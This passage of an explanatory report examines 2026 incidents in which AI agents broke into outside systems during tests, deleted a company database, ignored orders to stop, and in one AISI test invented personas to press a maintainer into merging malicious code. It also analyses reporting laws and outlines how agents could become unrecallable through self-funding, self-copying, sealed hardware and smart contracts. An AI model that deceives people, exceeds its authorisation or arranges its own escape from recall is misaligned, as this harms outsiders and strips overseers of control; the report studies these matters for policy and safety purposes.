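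Legislators added the requirement of actual harm late in the process. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists ways in which they had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". One was to limit certain categories of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm. The analysis does not name these categories, but they were presumably the two that now require death or bodily injury. Legislators also dropped independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

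Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill at that point. Three others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless legislators amended it further. The analysis doesn't list any objections from these groups to the incident categories. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported the bill.

The change fits poorly with the purpose of the reporting system, which, according to the committee's analysis, was to identify and mitigate potential harms before they escalated into catastrophes. If a developer has to report a loss of control only after an injury, its report can't warn of the first injury. The same analysis illustrates loss of control with examples from research, including a model that tried to cheat at chess by hacking its opponent and another that was ready to blackmail an engineer in a staged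 test. None of the examples involved an injury, so none would have been reportable as a loss of control.

In July, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still thought the law was strong, that he had worked hard to produce a bill the governor would sign, and that there was more to do. By September he was more critical. Pho reports that he said Governor Gavin Newsom should have gone with the original draft, apparently meaning SB 1047, Wiener's broader bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

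SB 1047 would probably have covered the July intrusion. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, and a critical failure of technical controls, as long as the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident, even if it had hurt no one. Wiener's criticism is therefore well founded on this point, but the bill would also have imposed many duties unrelated to incident reports, and Newsom objected to its general approach. He argued that it focused on the largest models regardless of how people used them and could give the public a false sense of security.

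OpenAI asked in August 2026 for the law to be widened. In September it proposed broader national and international mechanisms for reporting incidents, according to Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, which determine who has to report, but not to the definition of a critical safety incident. Legislators would need to pass another bill to change what developers have to report.

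### New York, the European Union and Congress

New York narrowed its law in a similar way. The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, passed the state legislature in June 2025 with a definition close to the one in SB 1047. It would have required developers to report, for example, a model that acted autonomously without a user's request, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's law more closely. The amended act largely adopts California's categories but keeps the 72-hour reporting deadline. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

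The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Unlike California's loss-of-control category, this definition doesn't depend on whether anyone had control of the system.

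The July intrusion might qualify in two ways. It could count if the agents unlawfully exposed Europeans' personal data, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. KQED reported in July that it was unclear whether the agents had taken any customer or partner data. Hugging Face also had to rebuild machines, which might count as serious harm to property. But the act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Only one of the two OpenAI models involved was on sale, so whether the act applied could depend on what each model did.

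Developers can voluntarily use the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires signatories, including OpenAI, to assess the risk of loss of control, which it describes as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This description is broad because losing any one of these abilities is enough. In July, OpenAI was able to shut down its agents, but it would be hard to argue that it was reliably directing them. The description also has no harm threshold and does not require the loss to be hard to reverse.

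However, that description determines which risks a company must assess, and the code has separate rules for reporting incidents. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, explicitly including cyberattacks and cases where a model copies its own weights out of a company's systems. The reporting rules apply throughout a model's life, including before its release. Of the rules in force in July, the breach-reporting rule fits the intrusion best, and it doesn't depend on whether OpenAI had lost control.

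The broadest definition is in a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. Its definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which an AI system acts contrary to its instructions, breaks its operators' rules, changes its safety constraints without authorisation, operates beyond its intended scope, pursues goals its designers or operators did not intend, or subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms. The July agents would meet this definition whatever they were trying to achieve, because they operated beyond their intended scope as soon as they left the sandbox. A chatbot that answers in English after its user asks for French would also meet it, because it acts contrary to its instructions.

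That breadth matters less because the bill uses the definition mainly for testing. It would set up a Department of Energy programme to evaluate advanced AI systems, and developers would have to take part before releasing one. An evaluator may well want to know about every kind of disobedience, including the harmless kinds. But a government office could not do anything useful with a report every time a chatbot ignored an instruction.

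| Text | What has to happen | Deadline for reporting | Would the July intrusion count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or bodily injury, catastrophic harm, or deception that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days | No, according to the state |
| RAISE Act as first passed | One of several failures that demonstrates an increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours | Probably |
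| RAISE Act as amended | Largely the same as in California | 72 hours | Probably not |
| EU AI Act | Serious harm to people, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | Without undue delay | Arguable |
| EU Code of Practice | One of the act's outcomes, or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days, depending on the event | Probably, as a cyberattack |
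| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Any of several kinds of disobedience or evasion | None, because the definition is for testing | Yes |

### California's count of more than 80

In July KQED asked how often models in development had gone rogue at companies that chose not to disclose it, and wrote that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since obtained a partial answer for one company. His office opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident and then served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November.

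The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI recently admitted to having "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing". The accompanying press release said "at least 80", as Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) notes.

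The complaint's introduction gives examples of what OpenAI's agents did but does not define loss of control. It describes unauthorised access to, and attacks on, databases of widely used code, informational websites and foreign government databases containing health information. It also mentions agents that gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems. In each example, agents got into systems they had no permission to enter. The examples do not depend on anyone being injured or on whether OpenAI could still stop the agents once it noticed them.

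It is harder to tell what counts as one incident. The complaint treats the attack on Hugging Face, which involved about 700 agents, as a single event and mentions the compromise of OpenAI's internal systems separately. If the 80 incidents were counted the same way, each could involve anywhere from one agent to several hundred. News reports gave figures from two agents to about 700 for the July attack alone, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *California's OpenAI Lawsuit* (2026), an AI-generated comparison of press coverage.

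It is also unclear how many of the incidents were secret. Mills says OpenAI never publicly disclosed at least 80 incidents, some of which exposed personal information such as employee records. But Mills counts the Hugging Face attack among them, which OpenAI disclosed in July. The Stochastic Parrot reports that another outlet, NOTUS, compared the 80 with 27 public cases of misaligned models. Some of the 27 may be among the 80, and the two figures may rest on different definitions. According to the complaint, OpenAI refused to give the state detailed information about all the incidents it knew of and mostly supplied material that was already public, along with redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

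The complaint criticizes OpenAI for a "loss of control" but rejects the word "rogue", arguing that talk of rogue AI evokes science fiction. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because the company had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. On this view, the agents' motives are largely irrelevant to whether OpenAI lost control of them.

The intrusion did not have to be reported under SB 53, but it is the main example in Bonta's lawsuit of a company losing control of its AI. California's two positions are consistent because SB 53 covers only some losses of control and the lawsuit rests on other laws. Bonta accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, and neither claim requires a death or injury. The state is seeking financial penalties and court-ordered changes to the company's practices (Katz, 2026, *California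 Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*).

How the court counts violations could also affect the penalties. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its main company. If each loss of control were one violation, 80 of them would cost $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted, for example, each customer the company had misled about its safeguards.

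OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified, according to Mills. He called the problem misaligned model activity and said the company was committed to addressing it. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI also announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing. Pusateri did not dispute the figure of 80 in the reply Mills reports. If other companies do have the same problem, that is a reason to ask them for their figures, but most have no legal duty to publish any.

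### How broad should the trigger be?

The main argument for a narrow trigger is that companies and officials can apply it. A developer knows whether somebody has died, and it can't easily justify not reporting a death. A narrow trigger also spares a small government office from sorting through thousands of reports of harmless malfunctions and perhaps missing a dangerous one. When Wiener promoted his bill in 2025, he stressed that it would require reports only of "carefully defined" incidents.

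The figure of 80 weakens the argument about volume, at least for a trigger that covers more than injuries but not every disobedient chatbot. If several large developers had similar records, an office would receive hundreds of reports, which a few people could read. This estimate is rough because all 80 incidents took place during testing and their time span is unclear. Agents used in ordinary businesses would add more reports.

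The events of the summer also show how much the reporting deadline matters. Suppose the law had required OpenAI to report the agents' message board, which its staff discovered on 27 June. With California's 15-day deadline, the report could have arrived as late as 12 July, the day after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines. With a 72-hour deadline, it would have arrived by 30 June, more than a week before OpenAI launched the test that led to the attack. An official who read it might have done nothing, as OpenAI's staff did, but could have asked why isolated agents were able to talk to one another.

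Any reporting duty, broad or narrow, also depends on what the company notices. California's deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that monitors its agents carelessly will have less to report. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that METR and similar organisations have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. A law that covers more kinds of incident would do little about this unless it also required adequate monitoring.

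Broad reporting may also make companies less candid. The number OpenAI gave the attorney general became a headline allegation in a lawsuit, so other companies now have a reason to define loss of control as narrowly as they can before they count cases. American aviation has dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s by letting pilots report close calls confidentially, with some protection from penalties. California keeps incident reports out of the public record, but it does not protect companies that file them from being sued over the incidents. Such protection would be hard to defend in a case like July's, where another company was the victim.

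One possible compromise is to require a report whenever an agent enters a computer system outside its developer's network without the owner's permission. The owner would often have records of the intrusion, as Hugging Face did, and nobody would need to establish the agent's motive or wait for an injury. This rule would have covered the July attack from its first day. It would not have covered the message board on 27 June or the activity inside OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, the two occasions when the company's staff had a warning.

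## Has an agent gone rogue if it was pursuing the task it was given?

Several critics say no. They think "rogue" implies that an agent has acquired an aim of its own, and an agent that breaks into a company's servers to finish a test has not. Their opponents reply that the agent still did something nobody had allowed. The two sides are often answering different questions: whether the agent left its assigned aim, whether it exceeded its authorisation, whether it knew it was doing so, and who is answerable for what it did. The answer to each question varies among the incidents of 2026.

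### Anthropic's search through its own tests

Two days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic began looking for similar events in its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet, and found six in which a model broke into real systems. Anthropic counts these as three incidents because four of the runs hit the same company.

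All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and had set no limits on where they could look. But the internet connection was live because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environments.

The most serious incident involved Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models. Its fictional target shared a name with a real company's website. In four runs the model had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real one, and broke in. It took login details and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Its written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the system as real in all four runs, but it never stopped for that reason.

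A newer model, Mythos 5, published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The model collected that company's login details and used them to get further into its systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation after all, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026.

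The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later worked out that the machine was unconnected to the exercise and must be real, and it stopped without anyone telling it to.

Anthropic considers this closer to a "harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment, though it grants the distinction is not sharp. (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.) Anthropic has an interest in that reading, because engineers can fix a harness more easily than a model's judgement. Still, Anthropic had given its models false information about where they were, which OpenAI had not done in July. The explanation fits the research model best and Opus 4.7 worst, since Opus 4.7 carried on after noticing the mistake.

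### A British government test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in the same week. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system, and within about an hour it had stopped the test responsible. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of hacking exercises by seven models. In 10 of them, agents took actions on the live internet that AISI had not sanctioned, 19 actions in total. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. (The Institute for Security and Technology, or IST, gives a total of 17, with 15 by Mythos 5, which does not match AISI's own count.)

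Most of the 19 actions came from a single agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent invented several people to press a maintainer into approving the code. A diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), suggests that the agent picked the project because it mistakenly thought it was related to the exercise. When a member of the public warned that the code was malware, the agent planned to wait a few minutes before posting a supportive comment from one of its invented people, so that the comment would look independent. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

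Unlike Anthropic, AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because until then it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it had no permitted way to solve the exercise. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, since agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed to solve it.

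### Two agents doing ordinary work

Agents have also overstepped in everyday jobs. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case from late April, when a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test copy of the systems of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent ran into a problem with its login details and tried to fix it. In an unrelated file it found an access token, a kind of digital key, for the company's cloud storage, and used it to delete a storage volume. The deletion took about nine seconds and erased the live customer-facing database along with the backups. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but the token allowed the agent to delete live data and the cloud provider did not ask for confirmation.

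In another incident early in 2026, an AI agent used by Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, deleted her emails in bulk. According to *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026), she had told it not to act without her approval. It ignored her repeated orders to stop, and she had to cut it off by what Krueger calls the digital equivalent of pulling the plug.

Both accounts are secondhand and leave out much, including the exact wording of the instructions. They are still useful because nobody asked either agent to hack anything, and in both cases a person had explicitly forbidden what the agent did.

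### The case against "rogue"

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, sees the test incidents as an old problem in machine learning, in which systems find shortcuts that technically achieve their goal but defeat its purpose. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American in *AI agents went rogue again*. In her view, talk of rogue AI hides the human decisions that made the incidents possible. She is more worried about people who deliberately give capable agents the means to cause harm.

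The neuroscientist Anil Seth similarly says of Anthropic's tests that the agents were doing exactly what people had told them to do (quoted in Ahmed 2026, *'Going rogue'*). They had indeed been told to find the hidden information, but his description is less accurate for the four runs in which Opus 4.7 recognised a real company and carried on.

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, bases his objection on how agents work. A program describes the task to a language model and requests the next step. The program carries out that step, reports the result and requests another, perhaps for days. Newport argues that language models produce plausible text, and that plausible next steps are not always acceptable. Developers train their models further to correct this, but he thinks this training is too crude to instil human norms. He compares running these agents unsupervised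 to strapping a weed trimmer to a dog. If the dog jumped the fence and damaged the neighbours' cars, he argues, people would call the owner foolish rather than say the dog had gone rogue.

Newport makes a good case for negligence, but he rejects only the idea that agents have secret agendas, which is one meaning of "rogue" among others. METR used the word in 2024 for an AI that no human controls, and in that sense it would fit the loose dog until somebody caught it. Newport's comparison with safer kinds of AI is also weaker than it looks. He points out that nobody fears AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, but AlphaFold has no tools for breaking into anything.

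The argument in *There are no "rogue" AI agents* (Higgins, 2026) depends on taking "rogue" to imply that an agent independently decided to do something prohibited. Higgins was writing after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had got into Australian and American government databases while gathering information, and he saw no sign that anyone had prohibited this. His main evidence is a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a continuing review of how agents used the internet. The post does not mention any restrictions, but that is weak evidence that there were none.

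AISI's test fits his description better, because its agents had no explicit rule against what they did. The PocketOS and email incidents do not fit it at all. IST mentions another awkward case, in which OpenAI told a model to post its results only to Slack, an office messaging service. The model spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox so that it could post them on the public site GitHub.

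Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, makes a political version of the argument. At an event in Austin on 25 September, he said he would resist the idea that agents "break loose" or have their own wills and desires. He added, as quoted in WCBM's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (2026), that in many cases companies had announced a loss of control even though the audit trails showed that the agents had followed instructions. He thinks the word "rogue" shifts responsibility from companies to their tools.

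Ferguson's factual claim is too strong for the best-documented cases. OpenAI instructed its agents to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face. AISI gave its agents a hacking exercise, but the idea of inventing people to deceive a stranger came from one of the agents.

### The case for it

Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the campaign group Evitable, was already using the word "rogue" in March. Besides the email incident, he cites an agent that published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code, and a Chinese agent that diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. He sees three events in three weeks as a pattern, and writes that AI systems are "literally going rogue, disobeying instructions, and resisting shutdown".

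The email incident supports that description well, because the agent disobeyed both a standing instruction and repeated orders to stop. The other two support it less, because Krueger does not mention anyone telling the first agent not to publish, and he concedes that nobody knows why the second mined cryptocurrency. Three anecdotes also can't show that agents are becoming less obedient, since people are running many more agents. His conclusion that governments should shut down advanced AI development worldwide needs much more argument than these cases.

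*On the Loose* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, applies "gone rogue" to the Hugging Face intrusion on narrower grounds, because the agents got into another company's networks and no human knew or approved. These grounds don't depend on the agents' goals. The foundation also notes that the agents never copied themselves out of OpenAI's own computers, so it is not using the term to mean a permanent escape.

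Altman has accepted something close to the same description. The German news report *Altman räumt zeitweisen Kontrollverlust bei KI ein* (2026) says in its headline that he conceded a temporary loss of control, and quotes him calling the breakout a security incident for which OpenAI was not looking for excuses. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*, reports that in October he said OpenAI would disclose more cases of models acting without permission, though none as severe as those already public. An admission like this deserves some weight because it exposes his company to lawsuits. Some sceptics suspect AI companies of exaggerating such incidents to advertise their models' abilities, but that motive is harder to attribute to AISI, which has no model to sell.

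AISI avoids "rogue" and calls the behaviour "unsanctioned". It stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox and that AISI's own choices partly enabled what happened. It still considers the incident serious, for reasons that don't depend on the agents having aims of their own. The deception was sustained and targeted real people, and it emerged as a way of completing the task without anyone having instructed the agents to deceive. AISI had never seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. It also judged that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agent from succeeding.

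Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, similarly argued in Scientific American that agents from several developers repeatedly used methods their operators had not authorised when those methods looked useful. He said developers still can't prevent this, despite having enormous commercial reasons to do so. If he is right, the human errors Mitchell describes made this behaviour possible but don't explain why the agents did it.

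Haggstrom objects that the phrase "didn't go rogue" sounds too reassuring. He cites the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI given the job of making paperclips destroys the world by pursuing only that job. If even this AI doesn't count as rogue because it never changed its aim, he argues, then hearing that an AI has not gone rogue should not reassure us.

### Aim and authorisation come apart

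An agent can pursue the task it was given and still exceed its authorisation. A courier who drives across a stranger's garden to deliver a parcel on time is doing the job he was assigned, but that doesn't settle whether he was authorised to drive there.

| Incident | Did the agent keep its assigned aim? | Did it exceed its authorisation? | Did it know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Mostly | Yes | Some agents did |
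| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes, the company had not agreed | It recognised that the target was real |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Yes | Yes, the affected companies had not agreed | It suspected so, then talked itself out of it |
| Anthropic, research model | Yes, until it stopped | Yes, the company had not agreed | Only late in the run, and then it stopped |
| AISI | Yes | Yes, though it broke no explicit rule | Unclear |
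| PocketOS | Apparently | Yes, it broke written rules | Unclear |
| Yue's emails | Probably | Yes, it broke direct orders | Unclear |

In every incident in the table, an agent exceeded its authorisation, but none clearly shows an agent with an aim of its own. All of them would therefore count as "rogue" under a definition that requires only a lack of authorisation, and none would if the definition required a new aim.

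An agent's assigned goal can be hard to identify. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Critics of the word "rogue" say the agents were pursuing exactly those goals. Both can be right, because by "goals" the critics mean the instruction to produce a proof of success, and OpenAI presumably means the purpose of the test.

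Authorisation is complicated too, because it can mean that an action is allowed by the operator's instructions, by the operator's software or by the owner of the affected property. At PocketOS, the instructions forbade the deletion but the token permitted it. Brinsa treats instructions and access as two layers of authority and argues that access usually determines how much damage an agent can do. That is a good reason to restrict tokens, but the token's permissions didn't make the deletion authorised.

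Considering whether the property owner gave permission also answers much of Higgins's argument. When an agent affects outsiders, the lack of a rule from its own operator is weak evidence that it hasn't gone rogue. AISI never told its agents not to deceive a software maintainer, but it had no right to permit that either. GitHub, which hosted the project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions had violated its terms of service.

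### Did the agent know?

The public evidence about what agents knew comes mainly from reasoning records, the text a model writes while working out what to do. One of the July agents, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), wrote that attacking external systems was "outside intended scope". It then argued for continuing on the grounds that the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

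The AISI records are harder to interpret. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent thought it likely that GitHub was "genuinely real" but seems to have concluded that the developers it was deceiving were part of the exercise. AISI describes the evidence as mixed and cannot say when the agent understood that its actions had real-world effects.

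Anthropic says Opus 4.7 assumed the real company was part of the challenge, but it reports this reasoning in only two of the four runs. In the other two, the model apparently recognised that the system was real and attacked it anyway, which looks like the worst behaviour in any of the three incidents. Anthropic notes that its newest model behaved best, but warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

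A definition of "rogue" should not require the agent to know that its actions affect real systems. Mythos 5 concluded on poor grounds that it was in a simulation, and never reconsidered, even when real computers began installing its package. If the definition required knowledge, this poor judgement would count in the model's favour, and a model that always assumed it was in a test could never go rogue. Whether the agent knew is more useful for choosing a remedy. Better information about the environment might have stopped an agent that was honestly mistaken, but would do little to stop one that knew and continued.

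### Who is answerable?

Ferguson is right that companies could use the word "rogue" as an excuse. Kate Crawford, who researches AI at the University of Southern California, calls the general problem "accountability laundering". Ahmed reports that she described how the designer, the company deploying a system, its business client and the end user can each blame somebody else.

But calling an agent rogue doesn't clear the company that ran it. Altman conceded a temporary loss of control while saying he was not making excuses. A company is responsible for an agent that escapes, even if nobody told it to, just as a zoo is responsible for an escaped tiger. If anything, claiming that an agent escaped is admitting that the safeguards failed. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the summer's incidents had different causes, but that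 in all of them nobody was monitoring the agents properly. This criticism applies whether or not the agents were rogue.

Ferguson's own comparison, that the man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences, is less suitable than Newport's. It fits a criminal who orders an agent to rob a bank, but it fits the July tests badly because nobody at OpenAI aimed anything at Hugging Face. A company could defend itself by saying that it never told the agent to do what it did. That defence is weaker against a claim of negligence, which depends on what precautions the company should have taken.

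The difference matters in law. In Senate testimony reported in Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm agrees that agents are not independent of their makers but doubts that hacking laws cover them well. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, applies to a person who intentionally gains access to a computer. If an agent breaks in and no human meant it to, it is hard to say who had the intention. Consumer protection law depends less on intent, and the FTC is already using its powers. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reports that the agency plans to demand information and testimony from Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and others.

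Several parties may also share responsibility. Brinsa separates the developer, who sets an agent's default behaviour, from the company that gives it access and the user who makes the request. At PocketOS, one could blame the model for breaking its rules, the company for leaving a powerful token where an agent could find it, or the cloud provider for not asking for confirmation. In Anthropic's tests, both Anthropic and Irregular failed to check the connection. Anthropic has said it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That is a sensible way to approach repairs, but a court could still divide the blame differently.

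### Which evidence would settle a case?

Seeing the prompts would settle most arguments about what the agent was assigned to do and what rules it was explicitly given. IST has asked what the test prompts said, since without them outsiders can't tell a model's own choices from badly specified limits. In the government database case, the full instructions would show whether Higgins is right that nobody had prohibited hacking. In the deleted email case, an investigator would need Yue's original request and a log showing whether her orders to stop reached the agent while it was still working, because ignoring an order is a different fault from never receiving it.

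Records of permissions show what an agent could do, who gave it that power and for what purpose. At PocketOS, they would show who created the token and whether anyone meant the agent to have it. The records also need to cover outsiders, because an operator's files won't show whether the owner of another system agreed. Zweifel-Keegan expects companies will have to log who authorised each task, what permissions they granted and what limits they enforced.

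Reasoning records are the best evidence of what an agent knew, if the model wrote them while it was acting. They can be incomplete or misleading, so an investigator should compare them with what the agent did. If an agent concealed its actions from outsiders, that is some evidence that it expected them to object. The PocketOS agent's written "confession", which listed the principles it had violated, is much weaker evidence. The agent wrote it after the deletion, and a language model can produce a convincing account of its motives whether or not the account is true.

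Investigators can also rerun a test with one thing changed. Anthropic thinks its models might have acted differently if the prompt had told them they had internet access, or had clearly stated which systems were in scope. Repeating the exercise in a sealed environment, with and without these changes, would show how much of the behaviour came from the false information. As of the end of July, Anthropic planned to publish one lightly redacted transcript, from the run with the malicious package, and was withholding the others to protect the companies affected. The withheld transcripts included all four runs in which Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real.

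## Does an agent count as uncontrolled if its operators released it on purpose and cannot recall it?

A programmer could give an AI agent some money, tell it to find and fix bugs in free software, and set it up so that nobody, including her, can change its instructions or switch it off. The agent would be disobeying nobody by doing that job, even though it couldn't be stopped. In most of the incidents of 2026, by contrast, agents did things that nobody had permitted, and their operators could shut them down once they noticed.

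The programmer's act is a deliberate release, which means starting an agent on purpose and either giving up the ability to recall it or never having had it. Whether her agent is uncontrolled has three plausible answers: yes, because nobody controls it now; no, because she gave up control rather than losing it; or it depends on whether the agent later does things she did not want.

### How an operator gives up recall

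Most agents are easy to stop because somebody pays for the computers and the model they run on. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels through which an agent could progress until it no longer depends on that person.

A level 1 agent relies on a human sponsor for its accounts, computing and money, so the sponsor can stop it by closing the program or cancelling its credentials. A level 2 agent's expected revenue over some period (E[R]) is at least as large as its operating cost (C_op) for the model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. But it still runs in one place, and whoever hosts it can shut it down. A level 3 agent rents new servers and copies itself onto them. The copies survive as a group as long as new ones appear faster than other people remove them (λ_spawn > λ_takedown, in the paper's notation). At level 4, the agent also rewrites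 its own tools and tactics when a platform blocks it. Qu and colleagues call this "launch-and-detach", because the agent no longer needs the person who launched it.

In April 2026 they knew of no agent that had reached level 4. They based this partly on a 2025 benchmark of freelance jobs, on which even leading agents succeeded about 2.5% of the time. Agents have improved a great deal since, so that figure is a weak guide to what agents could earn now.

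Operators can give up recall more quickly by using technology built to resist interference, such as a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Hu and Fangting (2026) explain in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* that an agent can create its own cryptographic keys inside one, so the person who deployed it cannot extract the keys, inspect the agent or sign anything in its place. The machine's owner can still unplug the machine, but on a network with many owners the agent may be able to run elsewhere.

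Blockchains, shared ledgers kept by thousands of separate computers, can also hold smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically and that their authors cannot withdraw. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* is a speculative design work built around a fictional technical standard dated 2035, but these technologies exist. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) likewise warns that nobody can delete or change a smart contract, including one that deploys or manages agents, and that there may be no practical way to stop it.

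The claim that nobody can stop a system often means only that nobody can stop it alone. In 2016 an attacker drained money from The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. The people who ran Ethereum eventually undid the theft, but Hu and Fangting note that this took a contested split of the entire network. Qu and colleagues similarly say that self-sovereign agents would be hard for "any single actor" to shut down. It is debatable whether a large group of people controls an agent that they could stop only by acting together, especially if they have never met and disagree about whether to try.

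An operator might give up the ability to recall an agent for several reasons. One is money, since an agent that doesn't depend on any one company can survive having its account suspended. Qu and colleagues expect others to release agents as open-ended experiments. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* mentions people who want to cause harm or to protect an AI system from interference, and AI researchers who believe humanity should hand control to superior machines. The 2026 edition adds that people who become emotionally attached to AI systems may try to free them on ethical grounds. Neither edition gives good evidence of how many people have such motives.

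An operator who wants the profits has some reason to keep control of the agent. In one arrangement that Qu and colleagues describe, all the copies share a wallet with the developer, who can cut off their funds by withdrawing the money. In another, each copy has its own wallet and the developer gets nothing. Qu and colleagues expect the profitable arrangements to appear first, so the first agents that nobody can recall may come from people who aren't trying to make money.

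### Yes, because nobody controls it now

METR's 2024 definition of rogue AI agents depends only on whether any person or organisation controls them. The International AI Safety Report's criterion is whether AI systems have come to operate outside anyone's control. Neither wording specifies how the AI came to be uncontrolled, so both seem to cover an agent that its operator released on purpose.

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* also discusses this possibility, which it calls "intentional loss of control". A single motivated person might "cede control" to a capable enough AI system by instructing it to resist interference and ignore any later requests. The report notes that researchers had done little work on safeguards against this. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that an AI could undermine human control because someone "designs or instructs it to do so", although they call misalignment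 the more common concern.

In 2023, Bengio wrote that a genocidal person building an AI would be the "fastest route to a rogue AI system", and called this "the somber case where a human intentionally builds a rogue AI". This is good evidence that he thought an AI could be rogue even if someone built it that way on purpose. It does not show that an AI is rogue just because its operators cannot recall it, since his definition depends on the capacity for catastrophe and nothing in his scenario prevents the builder from switching the machine off.

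The best argument for counting such an agent as uncontrolled is that the people it affects face the same problem whether its operators released it on purpose or lost control of it by accident. A skipper who points her boat at the harbour, jams the throttle and jumps overboard has not lost control in the same way as one whose steering fails, but the harbourmaster has to deal with a runaway boat in both cases.

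The operator's consent also covers only her own share of control. Before the release, a neighbour could ask her to stop the agent and a court could order her to. Afterwards she can't comply, so the neighbour and the court have lost their share of control without consenting to it.

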